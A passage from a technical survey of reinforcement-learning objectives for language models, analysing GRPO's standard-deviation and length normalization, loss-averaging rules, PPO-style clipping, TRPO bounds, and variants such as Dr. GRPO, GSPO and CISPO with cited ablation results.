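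DAPO discards unanimous groups and fills the batch with other prompts, which leaves the prompts' relative weights unchanged. Resampling the same prompt until it produced a mixed group would change them, raising the weight of a prompt with $p=0.99$ from 2.6 to 34.

Bay and Yearick estimate the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with known solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B. They assume one adjustable logit per problem. In very large groups, the division raises the share of the total gradient that comes from problems with solve rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of 8, the share rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Wasted samples may be the larger practical problem at that group size, since 44% of the groups are unanimous.

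The arcsine objective was derived after the fact rather than chosen in advance. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling to $p$ itself. They also point out that a policy able to solve every prompt maximizes all of these objectives, so the rescaling matters only when the model lacks the capacity to solve every prompt or training stops early.

### A case for dividing: speed

Training always stops early, so speed is a serious argument. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a prompt as a choice between a right and a wrong answer, controlled by one logit. If $q$ is the probability of the wrong answer and $\eta$ the learning rate, GRPO's update gives

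$$\frac{dq}{dt}=-\eta\,q^{3/2}(1-q)^{3/2}.$$

Without dividing by the standard deviation, both exponents become 2, and going from 50% to 99% correct takes 108 units of time (each $1/\eta$) instead of 20. Larger steps explain part of the difference, because the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is at most one half, so dividing by it at least doubles every step. Doubling the learning rate of the undivided version would cut its time to 54, which is still above 20. The calculation assumes very large groups. The speedup from dividing would be smaller in groups of 8, where the weight levels off at 2.6.

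Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that under mild conditions, dividing the update by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives a faster convergence rate. They interpret the division as an adaptive step size. But in their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the normalization schemes were statistically indistinguishable.

Bay and Yearick also simulated 6,000 one-logit prompts for 150 steps in groups of 8. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average solve rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 without the division. The simulation has no shared parameters, so it can't show whether giving extreme prompts more weight hurts performance on other prompts.

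### The policy at which GRPO settles

With a KL penalty in the loss, GRPO can come to rest before every answer is right. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, look for policies that the update leaves unchanged, ignoring clipping. In very large groups, such a policy satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-\dfrac{r(x,y)-\bar r_\pi}{\beta\,s_\pi}},$$

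where $\bar r_\pi$ and $s_\pi$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under $\pi$ itself.

Apart from $s_\pi$, this is the forward-KL optimum that Tang and Munos gave for K3 in the loss. It has a fraction where the KL-regularized optimum has an exponential. (Vojnovic and Yun call this direction of the KL "reverse".) Dividing by the standard deviation changes the penalty's strength from $\beta$ to $\beta s_\pi$, so the penalty weakens as the policy concentrates on one answer and $s_\pi$ shrinks.

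The earlier two-response example, with a reference probability of 0.2 for the better response and $\beta=0.5$, shows how much this matters:

| Rule | Probability of $a$, rewards 1 and 0 | Probability of $a$, rewards 0.1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized optimum | 0.649 | 0.234 |
| Forward-KL penalty, no division | 0.653 | 0.236 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.871 | 0.871 |

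When there are only two responses, GRPO reaches the same policy whether $a$ is slightly or far better than $b$. This loses no information when a program marks answers right or wrong, but a reward network's scores are supposed to measure how much better one response is, and GRPO discards that.

With very large groups, a policy trained with GRPO gives the better of two responses a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, however rare that response was under the reference policy. At $\beta=0.04$, the default in the training library TRL when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, this minimum is 99.8%. The KL-regularized optimum would also give the better response a probability close to 1 if the reference policy produces it reasonably often. If its reference probability were $10^{-12}$ and the reward gap were 1, the optimum would give it only 7%, although in practice GRPO would never sample such a response.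 Correcting the penalty with an importance ratio and not dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards restores the exponential form of the KL-regularized optimum.

### Why long wrong answers get off lightly

In the introduction's group of four, the one correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and the three wrong ones have $-0.58$ each. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, dividing by length gives each token of the short answer a coefficient of $-0.0058$ and each token of the long one $-0.00058$. Training then pushes down each token of the long answer a tenth as hard, though both answers are equally wrong. Among correct answers, the division favors short ones, because their tokens get a stronger push upwards.

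The division also spoils the baseline, because $b/|y|$ depends on the response and no longer averages out. In very large groups, and without the standard deviation, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-p}{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\Big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R}{|y|}\Big]-p\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\Big].$$

The first term favours short correct answers. The second comes entirely from the baseline and favours long answers, whether or not they are correct. The first term outweighs the second for correct answers, but nothing offsets the second for wrong answers, so the update favours long ones. The code also treats $p$ as a constant although it changes with the parameters, so the update fails the cross-derivative test of Nota and Thomas except where $\nabla_\theta p$ and $\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[1/|y|]$ are parallel. Dividing by length therefore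 generally leaves GRPO without an objective, whereas dividing by the standard deviation gives it a different objective in large groups.

### Three divisors and a compromise

An implementation has to combine the token losses into a single loss. GRPO averages them within each response and then across responses. DAPO averages over all tokens in the group. Liu and colleagues divide the summed token losses by a constant, such as the maximum response length. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes one average over the tokens of all the right answers and another over the tokens of all the wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of answers in its set.

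Suppose a group has two right answers of 200 tokens each and two wrong ones of 200 and 1,000 tokens, so that the advantages are $1$ and $-1$. The table gives the size of each token's coefficient, multiplied by 1,000:

| Rule | Right answers | Short wrong answer | Long wrong answer | Share of total weight on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average per response | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Average per token | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 75% |
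| Constant divisor (2,000 tokens) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 75% |
| Balanced | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 50% |

Only dividing by a constant reproduces the policy gradient, up to a scale factor that can be folded into the learning rate. Averaging per token weights all tokens within a group equally, but it divides by the group's total length, so each token counts for less when the prompt leads to long answers. Averaging over a whole batch reduces this effect because the total length of many groups varies less.

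Huang and colleagues regard the 75% as a bias, because wrong answers gain influence merely by being longer. *SPO++* (2026), a method for training agents, gives a general formula for the token-weighted average advantage after ordinary centring: the covariance of length and advantage divided by the average length, which is $-0.5$ in the example. But the policy gradient has the same imbalance, which can add noise but leaves the gradient's expected value correct if the baseline is valid. To remove the imbalance, *SPO++* subtracts the token-weighted mean instead. This is another choice of baseline, and in a large batch it barely changes the expected direction.

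### The evidence for Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH. With both methods, responses grew longer while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but mostly stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the benchmarks were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy did not suffer. This supports the account of length bias, but because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

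The paper's best-known results come from a full training recipe, not from this ablation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 and averaged 51.4% over five mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 38.2% with its best prompt format. Two other recipes, PRIME-Zero and SimpleRL-Zero, averaged 48.0% and 46.6%. The lead over PRIME-Zero depends on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On the other four benchmarks, PRIME-Zero averaged about 56% and the Dr. GRPO model about 53%.

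Liu and colleagues also suggest that length bias helped produce the very long answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO directly from a base model. Their own measurements on 500 MATH questions barely support this. Wrong answers grew from 1,039 characters in the base model to 8,206 in the trained model, and correct ones from 621 to 4,965. Both grew about eightfold, whereas length bias should have lengthened the wrong answers more. The comparison is rough, since the trained model solves harder questions, which need longer answers.

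Smaller experiments suggest the bias is real. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer answers than models trained on correct ones alone. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to GSM8K questions from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212, but the test covered only 100 questions. Removing the bias doesn't always change an experiment's conclusions. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only positive samples with training on only negative ones and found the same trends with Dr. GRPO as with GRPO.

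### "Tricks or Traps"

By mid-2025, published advice conflicted on nearly all of these choices. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested the choices one at a time in a single codebase. They used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each in a base version and an aligned version that had already been trained further. Their standard setup used PPO's loss without a critic, 128 prompts per batch, 8 responses per prompt and at most 8,192 tokens per response.

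The training data consisted of three sets of 5,000 problems. The easy set came from GSM8K and the easiest level of MATH, the medium set was the easiest part of DeepMath-103k, and the hard set was a sample of DeepMath-103k weighted towards difficult problems. The paper reports scores on six mathematics benchmarks, mostly as training curves.

| Change | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the standard deviation | Easy data | More stable, more accurate |
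| Drop the standard deviation | Hard data | Little difference |
| Keep the group mean, but divide by the whole batch's standard deviation | Both base models, easy and hard data | Better than the group's standard deviation |
| Average per token instead of per response | 8B base model | Faster and more accurate, especially on hard data |
| Average per token instead of per response | 8B aligned model | Worse in most settings |

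On the easy data, the model soon got nearly everything right, so the standard deviation of the rewards fell towards zero and dividing by it magnified the updates. This fits the theory, but the ablation removed the division from a version that normalized over the whole batch, so it doesn't directly test GRPO's division within each prompt.

The batch's standard deviation is the same for every prompt in an update, so dividing by it changes the step size between batches but doesn't favour extreme prompts. The objective therefore stays close to plain $p$, and the combination that worked best also departs least from the policy gradient. *Tricks or Traps?* pairs this combination with per-token averaging and calls the result Lite PPO, which beat both GRPO and DAPO in average accuracy over the six benchmarks.

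The results for aligned models are harder to interpret because reinforcement learning improved their accuracy by only about 2%, which leaves little room for one averaging rule to beat another.

### Later ablations of the standard deviation

Later papers treat the batch's standard deviation as a reasonable choice but differ on how much it matters. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025) compared using the group's standard deviation, the batch's, and neither. It adopted the batch's as theoretically sound and marginally better.

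On agent tasks, dropping the division has done real damage. *SeeUPO* (2026) reports average scores on two benchmarks for agents that use tools:

| Normalization | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1 |
| Group's standard deviation | 60.3 |
| Batch's standard deviation | 60.8 |

The paper's convergence theory most clearly favours the version without normalization, but that version did worse by 13 points. *GAGPO* (2026), another method for agents, also did worst without normalization. But it did worse when normalizing over the batch than over the group, which contradicts *Tricks or Traps?*.

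Smaller steps could explain much of the damage from removing the division. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, removing it shrinks every step by at least half, and by far more when success is rare. A fair test would retune the learning rate for the undivided version. *SeeUPO* reports a large drop in performance without the division and a tiny difference between the results for its two divisors, as one would expect if the scale of the updates mattered more than the weighting of prompts.

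### Later ablations of the averaging rule

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of averaging. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris, for 500 steps in groups of 16 and changed only the averaging rule. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, first at its peak and then at the last step:

| Model and data | Per response (%) | Per token (%) | Balanced (%) |
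|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that per-token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and per-response averaging suits Qwen3-1.7B. They explain the difference by response length. Lengths varied more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which makes giving each response equal weight more harmful, while Qwen3-1.7B had the larger gap in length between right and wrong answers. The result also resembles the split between base and aligned models in *Tricks or Traps?*, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model and Qwen3-1.7B, judging by its name, is an aligned one.

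The pattern has exceptions. Per-response averaging finished ahead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO-17k, and per-token averaging had the higher peak on Qwen3-1.7B with Polaris. Balanced averaging finished first in three of the four settings, but its lead exceeded half a point in only one of them.

Huang and colleagues also plot the training loss, which stays near zero under per-response and balanced averaging but drifts well above it under per-token averaging. The formula in *SPO++* already implies such a drift whenever wrong answers are longer than right ones. Huang and colleagues take the drift as confirmation of a skewed gradient, but the loss value does not show whether the update direction is worse. A comparison with a constant divisor, the only one of the four rules that the policy gradient supports exactly, would help most, but they count Dr. GRPO as per-token averaging and did not run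 it separately.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* compares three ways of averaging the loss: over the tokens in each response, over the tokens in each prompt's group of responses, and over all tokens in the batch. The second, which DAPO uses, gives each prompt equal weight and led to the highest projected final performance. The batch-wide average, which is closer to dividing by a constant, had a lower projection.

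## Clipping the probability ratio

Clipping takes effect only once the policy has moved away from the old policy, the frozen copy that generated the samples, whereas normalization affects training even when every sample comes from the current policy. Clipping has its origins in a theorem about how far a policy can safely move in one update.

### From a guarantee to a rule of thumb

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$, and let $A_\pi(s,a)$ be the advantage of choosing token $a$ after prefix $s$ if $\pi$ writes the rest. The gain from replacing $\pi$ with a new policy $\pi'$ is the sum of these advantages along responses that the new policy writes:

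$$J(\pi')=J(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Because there are no samples from the new policy $\pi'$ yet, the usual surrogate, $L_\pi(\pi')$, uses the new policy's token probabilities but takes the prefixes from the old policy $\pi$. Its value and gradient match those of $J$ at $\pi'=\pi$, so a small enough step that raises $L$ also raises $J$, but this does not determine how small the step must be.

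Kakade and Langford answered it in 2002 for policies that mix the old policy with a new one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), extended the answer to all policies. Let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any prefix (half the sum of the absolute differences in token probability), and let $A_{\max}$ be the largest absolute advantage. Then

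$$J(\pi')\ge L_\pi(\pi')-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

The largest KL divergence at any prefix is at least $\alpha^2$, so it can take the place of $\alpha^2$. Maximizing the right-hand side can't make the policy worse, because at $\pi'=\pi$ it equals $J(\pi)$. The practical algorithms depart from this in steps:

| Step | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Maximize the surrogate minus the theorem's penalty | No update makes the policy worse, if the advantages are exact |
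| Replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence (TRPO) | Lost, because the limit isn't tied to the size of the gain |
| Limit the average KL divergence instead of the largest (TRPO) | A heuristic in 2015, though later proofs limit the possible damage |
| Clip each ratio and drop the limit (PPO) | Nothing bounds the KL divergence |

The first departure is hard to avoid. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $A_{\max}=1$, the constant is 39,600, so an update with a KL divergence of only 0.001 must raise the surrogate by almost 40 before the theorem guarantees any improvement. For the averaged limit, *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proved a bound that penalizes the average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) bounded how much worse a single update under this limit can make the policy.

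### PPO's four cases

Write $w$ for the importance ratio of a token. PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(wA,\;\text{clip}(w,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big],$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the band with the nearest bound. The unclipped branch has the gradient $wA\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Outside the band the clipped branch is a constant, so its gradient is zero. With $\epsilon=0.2$:

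| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Coefficient on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

PPO drops a token's gradient only when the ratio has already moved past the bound in the direction that increases the objective. If the ratio has moved in the opposite direction, the gradient remains and pushes it back.

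Schulman and colleagues call this objective a pessimistic bound, but it bounds the unclipped surrogate, not $J$. The surrogate can overestimate the performance of a distant policy, and the theorem's penalty covered that error. Clipping also doesn't keep the ratio inside the band. A token with a ratio of 1.3 and a positive advantage contributes no gradient to move the ratio back towards 1, and because all tokens share parameters, the gradients of other tokens can push it further out.

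When the advantage is negative, clipping sets no upper limit on the coefficient's magnitude, so a ratio of 10 and an advantage of −1 give a coefficient of −10. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) objects that, when the advantage is positive, a token whose probability has already risen gets a larger weight than one whose probability has lagged, so the rise reinforces itself until the token's ratio reaches the clipping bound.

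At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so the update is the ordinary policy gradient. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) shows that a clipped update still improves the objective for small enough steps, provided that clipping removes less gradient than the margin by which the unclipped update would improve it. However, PPO needs clipping for the larger changes that accumulate over several steps on one batch, which this local guarantee does not cover.

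Schulman and colleagues originally supported clipping with experiments, training small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average score was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. With clipping, the average was 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 at $\epsilon=0.1$, 0.2 and 0.3, and with the best KL penalty it was 0.74.

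### Why the ratios are per token

For a language model one could treat the whole response as a single action. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the TRPO bound in this form, with the KL divergence taken over whole responses. In fact the surrogate then needs no penalty at all. The prompts don't depend on the policy, so the expected value of ratio times advantage over old samples is exactly $J(\pi')-J(\pi)$. (In the theorem, a task with one action has $\gamma=0$, and the penalty vanishes.)

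The obstacle is the variance of a response's ratio, which is the product of its token ratios. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, the product is about 2.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. If every token has a ratio of 0.999, the product for 1,000 tokens is about 0.37. A few responses would dominate every batch, and a band from 0.8 to 1.2 would exclude most of the rest, even though no token's probability had changed by more than 0.1%.

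Implementations therefore weight each token by its own ratio. This corrects for how likely the current policy is to choose the token after a given prefix, but not for how likely it is to write that prefix. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a principled gradient for stale samples needs both corrections. Leaving out the prefix correction is the same approximation as taking prefixes from the old policy in $L$. Language models are usually trained without discounting, which makes the constant in the TRPO theorem infinite, so the theorem gives no finite bound on the resulting error.

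### A derivation that ignores where the samples came from

Yao, Chen and colleagues proposed a different foundation in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (September 2025). They study the plain group-based update, which multiplies each $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ by $R_i-\bar R$ and uses no ratios or standard deviation. Their derivation has three steps.

First, they set up the familiar objective of reward minus a KL penalty, with strength $\tau$ and with the current policy $\pi_t$ as the reference. Its optimum is proportional to $\pi_t\exp(r/\tau)$. As in DPO, the partition function cancels between two responses to one prompt, which leaves a consistency condition for every pair:

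$$a_1=a_2,\qquad a_i=R_i-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_i\mid x)}.$$

Second, they penalize violations of this condition among the $K$ responses in a group:

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i<j}\frac{(a_i-a_j)^2}{(1+\tau)^2}.$$

Third, they take one gradient step from $\pi_\theta=\pi_t$. All the log-ratios are zero there, so $a_i-a_j$ is just $R_i-R_j$, and the sum over pairs collapses to the update

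$$\frac{2\tau}{(1+\tau)^2}\cdot\frac1K\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

This is the group-based update, with $\tau$ affecting only the step size. The derivation does not depend on the distribution the responses came from. After each step, the new policy becomes the reference and the derivation repeats, so no probability ratio appears.

A derivation that allows any data doesn't guarantee a good result on all data, and Yao and colleagues give a counterexample themselves. Three actions have rewards 0, 0.8 and 1, and a fixed behaviour policy samples them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.58. If the trained policy has one logit per action, the logits change in proportion to −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042 throughout training. The logit of the second-best action grows about three times as fast as that of the best one, so the policy converges to the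 second-best action. Importance ratios would correct this in expectation.

The re-derivation gives a reason for the update direction but, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't guarantee improvement or convergence. They draw two testable conclusions from it, that importance ratios should be unnecessary and that something has to keep the updates bounded.

### The GSM8K ablation

They tested both by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with groups of eight responses, varying how far the samples lagged behind the policy. One version dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A second version also dropped the importance ratio as a weight but kept PPO's rule for which tokens to exclude. At $\epsilon=0.2$, both versions performed almost identically to GRPO. Plain REINFORCE, which has neither ratios nor clipping, collapsed.

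They then widened the band from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 in the version without weights. Training sped up and remained stable, except in a stress test in which all samples came from the initial model. Raising GRPO's learning rate up to tenfold didn't close the gap, so the speedup did not come only from taking larger steps.

The result on clipping is more informative than the one on ratios, because removing the ratio weights couldn't change much. With a narrow band, the ratio changes the weight of a token inside it by at most 20%, and the only tokens kept outside the band are those whose probability has moved against their advantage. Even without the weights, the code still has to compute the ratio to determine which tokens to exclude.

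A further experiment shows that one-sided clipping matters. When every token outside the band was excluded, including those whose gradients would have brought their ratios back, training progressed quickly at first but tended to collapse. Restoring the corrective gradients for ratios far outside the band balanced speed and stability better.

None of these runs used a KL penalty towards a reference model or an entropy bonus, so clipping was the only restraint on the policy. Removing it was bound to look worse than it might have with a penalty in place. The runs also used an easy dataset, GSM8K, and a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, but results on a 3-billion-parameter model trained to use tools followed a similar pattern.

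### Two published methods reread

Yao and colleagues also apply their framework to two methods that have no clipping. Online Policy Mirror Descent (OPMD), from the developers of the Kimi models, starts from the same optimum but works with one response at a time, so the partition function doesn't cancel. Its developers estimate the function from samples and then approximate the estimate with the group's mean reward, which is accurate only for large $\tau$. The final loss is

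$$-\frac1K\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)+\frac{\beta}{2K}\sum_i\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\Big)^2.$$

In the new reading, the first term is already justified and the second is a regularizer, so the approximation is unnecessary and $\beta$ does not have to be large. The regularizer is $\beta$ times the K2 estimate of the KL divergence between the current and old policies. On fresh samples, this estimate has the same gradient as the reverse KL divergence.

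Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), from Meta, lowers the baseline from $\bar R$ to $\bar R-\beta$ to emphasize good samples. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, $\beta=0.1$ changes the advantages from 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.6 and −0.4. Yao and colleagues separate out the extra term this adds to the loss, $-\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$, which trains the policy to imitate its older version. In large groups, this term equals the forward KL divergence from the old policy to the current one, up to a constant. Lowering the baseline should therefore matter only for stale samples, since the divergence has zero gradient when the two policies agree.

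Neither reinterpretation changes a loss or refutes the original argument. The two methods also worked on GSM8K when the samples arrived late, a case the original papers had not covered. The coefficient and the baseline shift were both set to 0.1 in this test.

### Raising the upper bound, and what happens to entropy

If a token has an old probability of 0.01 and $\epsilon=0.2$, PPO stops pushing its probability up once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 can never reach its upper bound, which would be a probability of 1.08. The bound therefore restrains rare tokens most. *DAPO* (2025) sets the lower and upper bounds separately and raises the upper one to 1.28, which lets the rare token reach 0.0128. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the change as a way to keep responses diverse and avoid entropy collapse, in which the policy settles on a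 few choices too early.

Clipping can shift entropy even when the rewards are random. Suppose advantages are +1 or −1 by coin flip, whatever the policy writes, so that the unclipped update averages to zero. The old policy gives token $a$ a probability of 0.9 and $b$ 0.1, and earlier steps have moved the logit of $a$ up or down by 0.27 with equal probability. Only the ratio of the rare token $b$ leaves the band:

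- If $b$ has become rarer, its ratio is 0.78. Clipping removes the downward pushes on $b$ and keeps the upward ones, so the average update makes $b$ more likely.
- If $b$ has become more common, its ratio is 1.27. Clipping removes the upward pushes and keeps the downward ones, so the average update makes $b$ less likely.

The average gradient on the logit is 0.036 in the first case and 0.055 in the second, where the unclipped terms have larger ratios. The net effect of clipping at 0.2 is to make the rare token rarer and lower entropy. Under DAPO's bounds, the second case isn't clipped and the net effect reverses. The example covers only one token and one size of drift, so it doesn't predict how much entropy a real run would lose. But it does show that falling entropy alone isn't evidence that a model has learned from its rewards.

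### One decision for the whole response

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) (GSPO) replaces each token's ratio with the geometric mean of the ratios in the response, and clips that mean. According to *HISPO* (2026), every token then shares one factor, and the gradient is divided by the response's length. GSPO therefore brings back the per-response averaging that Dr. GRPO removed.

The argument for GSPO is that the reward applies to the whole response, so the importance correction should too. But GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is not the response's importance ratio. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the geometric mean is 1.001, while the response's ratio is about 2.7. The clipping bounds therefore have to be tight. Yao and colleagues used 0.9994 and 1.0008 when they trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B with GSPO. They found that removing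 the ratio as a weight left the learning curves mostly overlapping, but inside those bounds the weight differs from 1 by less than a tenth of a percent, so the overlap is weak evidence that the weight is unnecessary.

With those bounds and a positive advantage, GSPO would drop all 1,000 tokens of the response at 1.001. It would keep a response in which one token has doubled in probability and the other 999 are unchanged, because the mean ratio is 1.0007. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* raises both problems. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) includes in its comparisons an alternative that also accepts or rejects whole responses, but weights the accepted ones by their true ratio.

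### Keeping the gradient and capping the weight

CISPO, introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), keeps every token and caps its detached ratio at a constant $c$:

$$-\text{sg}\big(\min(w,c)\big)\,A\,\log\pi_\theta.$$

The original also allows a lower bound. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) still uses CISPO and sets this bound to zero. The stop-gradient is essential. Without it, the coefficient on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ for a token with an uncapped weight would be $wA(1+\log\pi_\theta)$, which has the wrong sign whenever the token's probability is below 0.37.

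On a fixed batch, the detached update also passes the cross-derivative test of Nota and Thomas, because each weight depends only on the log-probability that it multiplies. Integrating the update gives the objective that CISPO maximizes for each token, which is $wA$ up to the cap $c$ and $c\,(1+\log(w/c))\,A$ beyond it. For a positive advantage, PPO's objective is flat beyond its bound, whereas this one keeps rising logarithmically, so CISPO limits each token's contribution to the gradient but does not reduce it to zero. Lambert describes the cap as accepting some bias in return for lower variance.

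The table gives the coefficient on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ under each token-level rule:

| Rule | $A=1$, $w=1.25$ | $A=-1$, $w=0.7$ | $A=-1$, $w=1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO, 0.8–1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| DAPO, 0.8–1.28 | 1.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Clipping without weights, 0.8–1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| CISPO, cap of 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 |

Other designs fall in between. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a soft gate that shrinks a token's gradient as its ratio moves away from 1, and can shrink it faster for negative advantages. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, needed gradients for text they had spliced into responses. The old policy often assigned this text low probability, so its ratios quickly reached the upper bound. Their operator, $\text{sg}(\text{clip}(w))\cdot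 w/\text{sg}(w)$, has the value of the clipped ratio and gives the same kind of gradient as CISPO.

### Comparisons of the variants

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* compared loss types by their projected final performance. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that CISPO did best in that comparison among the algorithms developed over the preceding year.

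A newer result points the same way. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with eight responses per prompt and measured the share of mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts. They also tried each method with an extra factor that shrinks the advantages of groups in which most answers are right:

| Method | As published (%) | With the extra factor (%) |
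|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.1 | 70.3 |
| DAPO | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| CISPO | 73.2 | 76.8 |

We would expect this order if dropping the gradients of rare tokens narrows the range of solutions. But the published methods differ in more than clipping. DAPO also discards unanimous groups, and both DAPO and CISPO use per-token averaging. Adding the extra prompt-weighting factor to GRPO makes it score higher than plain DAPO without changing how it clips. The weighting of prompts can therefore matter as much as switching from one clipping rule to the next.

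### Clipping inside a DPO loss

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, carry PPO's clipping over to preference pairs, so that training can reuse a fixed dataset without drifting. Their method, P²O, takes a snapshot of the policy, makes several steps on a batch, and multiplies each implicit reward by the response's ratio to the snapshot:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\min\big(w_w\hat r_w-w_l\hat r_l,\;\bar w_w\hat r_w-\bar w_l\hat r_l\big)\Big),$$

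where the subscripts mark the chosen and rejected responses and a bar marks a clipped ratio. The full loss adds a KL penalty.

Unlike PPO's old policy, the snapshot didn't generate the responses, so the ratio has nothing to correct, and it changes the gradient from the first step. Differentiating $w_w\hat r_w$ gives $w_w(\beta+\hat r_w)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. At the snapshot, where $w_w=1$, the coefficient is $\beta$ times one plus the log-ratio to the reference. Once the chosen response's log-ratio falls below −1, the coefficient turns negative and training lowers that response's probability further. The log-ratio of a whole response can easily fall that far. In one of Mouiche and Bahi's DPO runs, it fell by 11.90 on average for chosen responses. The paper's appendix derives this factor but treats it as close to 1.

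Clipping also works differently here than in PPO. The clipped ratio multiplies $\hat r_w$, which still depends on the parameters, so a chosen response with a ratio of 1.3 keeps a gradient of $1.15\,\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ at Liu and colleagues' setting of $\epsilon=0.15$. They write that pairs outside the trust region contribute no gradient, but their own gradient formula gives a nonzero gradient for such pairs.

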